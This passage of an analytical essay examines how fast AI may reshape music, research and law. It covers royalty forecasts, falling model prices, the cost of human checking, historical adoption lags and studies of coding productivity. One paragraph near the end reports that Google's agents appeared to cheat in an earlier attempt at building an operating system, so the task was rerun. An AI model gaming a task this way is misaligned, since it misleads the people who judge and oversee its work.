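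Those percentages are largely expert judgement, drawn from about 50 interviews with people in the music and audiovisual industries and from workshops with CISAC's members. PMP Strategy says it validated the assumptions with the collecting societies and CISAC's team. These people know the market well, but they stand to benefit if governments believe AI threatens creators' income.

CISAC says it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". Its press release, *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), called on policymakers to protect creators' rights. This aim doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it gave CISAC little reason to challenge high estimates.

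The streaming forecast relied heavily on passive listening. PMP Strategy noted that 41 of the 100 most-followed Spotify playlists were for moods or activities, such as "Morning Coffee", and thought that platforms might fill such playlists with AI tracks to save on royalties. It was right that AI music would become good enough for them, but so far it has been wrong about what three of the platforms would do with it. Deezer, Qobuz and, to some extent, Spotify have kept AI music out of their recommendations.

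PMP Strategy expected AI to bring in about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 and 20% by 2028. The forecast was already much too high in 2025, when AI's share of streams on Deezer was no more than 3% and most of those streams were fraudulent and unpaid. AI's share at Apple was still below 0.5% in 2026, and would have to grow more than fortyfold in two years to reach 20%. On present evidence, the 20% forecast will probably prove far too high, although Deezer and Apple are only part of the market and AI's share could grow that fast if a large platform began to promote AI music.

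PMP Strategy also projected that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue, or €4 billion, at risk in 2028. This projection is harder to check because it compares actual revenue with what creators would have earned without AI, which nobody can observe, so rising royalties don't refute it. But the two figures imply that creators would collect roughly €12 billion to €13 billion in 2028. Collecting societies already exceeded that in 2025, taking in €14.06 billion for music, according to Europa Press' *Los creadores recaudan 15.500 millones en derechos de autor en 2025* (2026).

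Part of that increase came from adding an American collecting society to the figures for the first time. Without it, the music total would have been about €13.2 billion, so royalties would still have to fall for the projection to come true. Excluding the new member, royalty growth across all kinds of creative work did slow, from 7.8% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2024 and 5.3% in 2025. A fall in royalties from television and radio contributed to the slowdown, and AI may have too.

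The forecast for music libraries is more plausible, because a business that needs thirty seconds of cheerful music for an advert has no fans who would object to AI music. It may also be the hardest to check, because libraries don't publish a count like Deezer's. Video-makers can also generate tracks directly, so much of the AI music that replaces library music may never pass through a library.

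## Cost and the speed of institutional adoption

AI can already make songs for almost nothing, but few people listen to them. AI work in research and law costs more, and someone still has to check most of it. Forecasts for 2050 therefore depend on how fast the combined cost of producing and checking the work falls, and on how long institutions take to use AI once they can afford it.

### Cheaper text, dearer tasks

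AI companies charge by the token, which is a short word or part of a longer one, so the computing bill for a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model reads and writes. Reasoning models and agents use far more tokens than the chatbots of 2023 did. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a model uses thirty times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

Epoch AI gives the steepest estimate of falling prices. It tracked the cheapest model that could match a given score on any of six benchmarks, and found that the price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 cost 12 cents per million tokens and did better than GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. But the data stop in early 2025, and Epoch AI left out reasoning models because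 they use so many tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole benchmark runs instead, so their figures include the extra tokens. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest and best models on these benchmarks rose 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. New abilities therefore tend to cost more at first than earlier ones did, although their cost then falls quickly.

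| Study | Period | What it priced | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | 50-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole benchmark run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to mid-2026 | One benchmark question at a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens from all models on sale, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold (40%) |

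Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of a given AI ability falls more slowly as the ability ages. The price falls by a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, which keeps prices artificially low. He may be right, but if ending those subsidies doubled prices, it would undo only about three months of price declines at a rate of thirteenfold a year.

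The slowest estimated fall in prices is from Zhu (2026), *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu's index tracks the prices of all models on sale, adjusted for capability, rather than just the cheapest model that passes a test. It fell about 40% a year, but the whole decline came in 2025, with none in the first seven months of 2026. An August version of the paper also estimated the price of a completed task. Zhu withdrew that estimate in November because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and the data were not enough to determine whether the price per task had risen or fallen.

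For routine work in 2050, the disagreement between these estimates hardly matters. If a task costs $1,000 in computing today and the price falls 40% a year, it will cost less than a cent by then. Even if the price falls only about 10% a year, the bottom of Zhu's range, the task will cost less than $100. Zhu warns against forecasting from such a short period, but the fall could slow a lot and still make today's tasks cheap. Computing costs are more likely to limit the newest and hardest work, where they have been rising.

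Cost also varies greatly by model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared AI agents on data tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, while GLM, a Chinese model, cost 5.5 cents. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4.

Ord has complained that almost nobody asks what AI's growing time horizons cost. He calculates that over seven years, models became 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If computation grows with the product of the two, it rose by a factor of about 400 million, while the time horizon grew by a factor of roughly 10,000. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this hasn't made AI expensive compared with people. It estimates that the best models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of the cost of a person, and that this percentage hasn't risen as the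 tasks have grown longer.

### A cheap draft can still be expensive

The 3% figure leaves out the person who checks the work. Suppose an analyst who costs $60 an hour takes ten hours to write a review of evidence for a parliamentary committee. An AI draft costs 3% of that, or $18. The analyst spends four hours checking it, and if it is unusable she writes the review herself. The expected cost is

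g + c + (1 − p)h

where *g* is the cost of the draft, *c* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it is usable, and *h* the cost of writing the review from scratch.

| Method | Draft | Checking | Expected rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst works alone | None | None | None | $600 |
| AI draft, usable half the time | $18 | $240 | $300 | $558 |
| Free AI draft, usable half the time | $0 | $240 | $300 | $540 |
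| AI draft, usable nine times in ten | $18 | $240 | $60 | $318 |
| The same, with a one-hour check | $18 | $60 | $60 | $138 |

The AI draft costs 97% less than the analyst's, but using it saves only 7%. Making the draft free raises the saving by three percentage points. Better drafts and faster checks save far more, but cheaper tokens don't necessarily lead to either.

With free drafts, AI saves money only if *c* is less than *p* × *h*. If half the drafts are usable, checking a draft has to take less than half as long as writing one. If congressional lawyers do spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than writing their own, no success rate would make those drafts worthwhile. The example also favors AI, because it assumes the analyst catches every bad draft.

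A reader of Roodman and Bye's article called the full cost, including retries and human approval, "the price of trust", and expected it to fall much more slowly than thirteenfold a year. That seems likely while people do the checking, since their wages aren't falling. That would change if institutions let AI check AI, which depends on their willingness to adopt it as well as on cost.

### Factories that kept their shafts

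Electricity is the standard example of a technology that worked long before it produced large economic gains. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until around 1920.

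In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts running through the building, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners began by replacing the engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts, which brought modest savings. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-storey plants, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

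Making full use of electric motors meant building a new factory, and an old one that still ran was often worth keeping. Fast-growing industries adopted the motors first because they were building new plants anyway. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, and the economist Paul David linked roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

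A ministry that gives its drafters a chatbot but changes nothing else in its procedure is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. The ministry will save some time, but it won't learn how much a different procedure could save.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delay was shorter for newer technologies, and it began shrinking long before computers.

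The 45-year average is probably too long for AI in rich countries, because it includes poor countries that adopted old technologies very late. But it only measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country. It leaves out the additional time most factories or offices there took to change, while David's forty years include much of that time.

The table shows when a system would come into wide use after lags of 10, 25 and 45 years.

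| Year the system works well enough | 10-year lag | 25-year lag | 45-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2036 | 2051 | 2071 |
| 2030 | 2040 | 2055 | 2075 |
| 2040 | 2050 | 2065 | 2085 |

With a 45-year lag, only technology that worked by 2005 would be in wide use by 2050, which rules out language models. A 25-year lag would allow for the chatbots of 2025 but not the AI agents of late 2026. With a 10-year lag, AI developed as late as 2040 could be in wide use by 2050. The shortest and longest lags differ by 35 years, far more than the few years that separate most forecasts of an automated coder.

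### Many users, fewer changed firms

Individuals have adopted AI unusually fast. Four years after its launch, ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge help from a language model. The true share is presumably higher, since some authors won't mention such help.

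Firms have been slower to adopt AI. On one question in the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow at a steady rate. If AI follows such a curve through these two figures, half of American firms will use it by the end of 2029 and 90% by about 2035. Two rounded numbers are a weak basis for a curve, but even the slowest growth consistent with the rounding would reach 90% before 2040.

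A firm counts as an AI user whether it asks a chatbot to write an advert or has rebuilt its business around AI. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, comes closer to measuring deeper use. It found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on profit stayed at 37%. The agents may achieve little, or competing firms may all have cut their costs and passed the savings on to customers, in which case AI would raise productivity without raising profits.

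Software firms show more directly what happens between first use and results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others review before the company accepts them. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues treat its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

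A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and then kept growing with practice. The developers took until the tenth month to reach about double their earlier output. The gains were largest in code begun since 2022 and barely visible in the oldest code. This resembles David's account of the factories, in which new plants benefited before old ones.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed or fixed did not rise. AI may have removed the review bottleneck it created, or people may have stopped checking the code and problems may take longer to appear. He and colleagues had data only to April 2026, which is too soon to tell which explanation is right.

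Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools increased coding activity much more than software releases. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total use. They attribute the gap between coding and its results to human bottlenecks, which is what the weak-links models would predict.

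*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) shows an even larger gap. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Much of that AI code may have replaced code that people would have written in about the same time. Someone who knew only the 29% figure could easily have expected a much larger increase in output.

### Will institutions set the pace?

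In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Benchmark scores mainly measure progress in AI methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on AI improving slowly. A hospital or a court can't learn how an AI system fails in practice until it has used the system, and where mistakes can kill or imprison people, it has good reason to expand that use gradually. Rules and liability slow adoption further. Organisations also have to find out which jobs to redesign, and they can learn much of this only by trying. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI systems, with more and more jobs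 consisting of supervising them. On this view, a sudden jump in capability would give institutions more to adopt without speeding up adoption.

The most important objection is that AI can do much of the work needed to adopt it, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. An AI agent can connect old databases, rewrite outdated code, document procedures and train staff. If a shortage of skilled labour causes most of the delay, better AI will shorten it, and historical averages will be a poor guide to how long adoption takes. Most offices also don't need a new building, because people can use AI on computers they already own.

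But companies' claims that AI can do such work alone need careful reading. Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from scratch, with no further human guidance in the final run. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, pointed out that Google had not defined human intervention. Google's engineers had built software to restart agents that got stuck, and had rerun the task after agents in an earlier attempt appeared to cheat. An ordinary firm that wanted agents to rebuild its systems might need similar help.

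Competition could also shorten the lag. A firm that refuses to change can lose its customers to one that started with AI and has nothing to redesign. In the *AI 2027* scenario, governments face the same pressure because the United States and China each fear falling behind. But competition also takes time. If firms built around AI had 1% of a market and grew 30% a year relative to their rivals, they would reach half the market in about 17 years, or in less than seven if they doubled relative to their rivals every year.

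Both sides are probably right about different kinds of delay. AI can speed up work such as moving records and rewriting software, but it can do much less about delays in getting permission, finding someone to accept legal responsibility or waiting for results from patients. The ten months at He and colleagues' company, where management had already given permission and money was no obstacle, suggest that the first kind of delay can be short, but they are weak evidence about a hospital, where a regulator also has to agree.

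The pressure to adopt AI also differs between research, law and culture. A mathematician can start using it without asking anyone, and one who doesn't may see others publish first. A biology laboratory faces the same rivalry but may have to replace equipment and redesign experiments to use AI. In music, competition can work against AI, because a streaming service whose customers dislike AI songs gains by keeping them out of its recommendations. Parliaments face the least pressure, because a rival can't take over a country's lawmaking by drafting statutes faster. Voters who want quicker laws can only elect different people to the same parliament.
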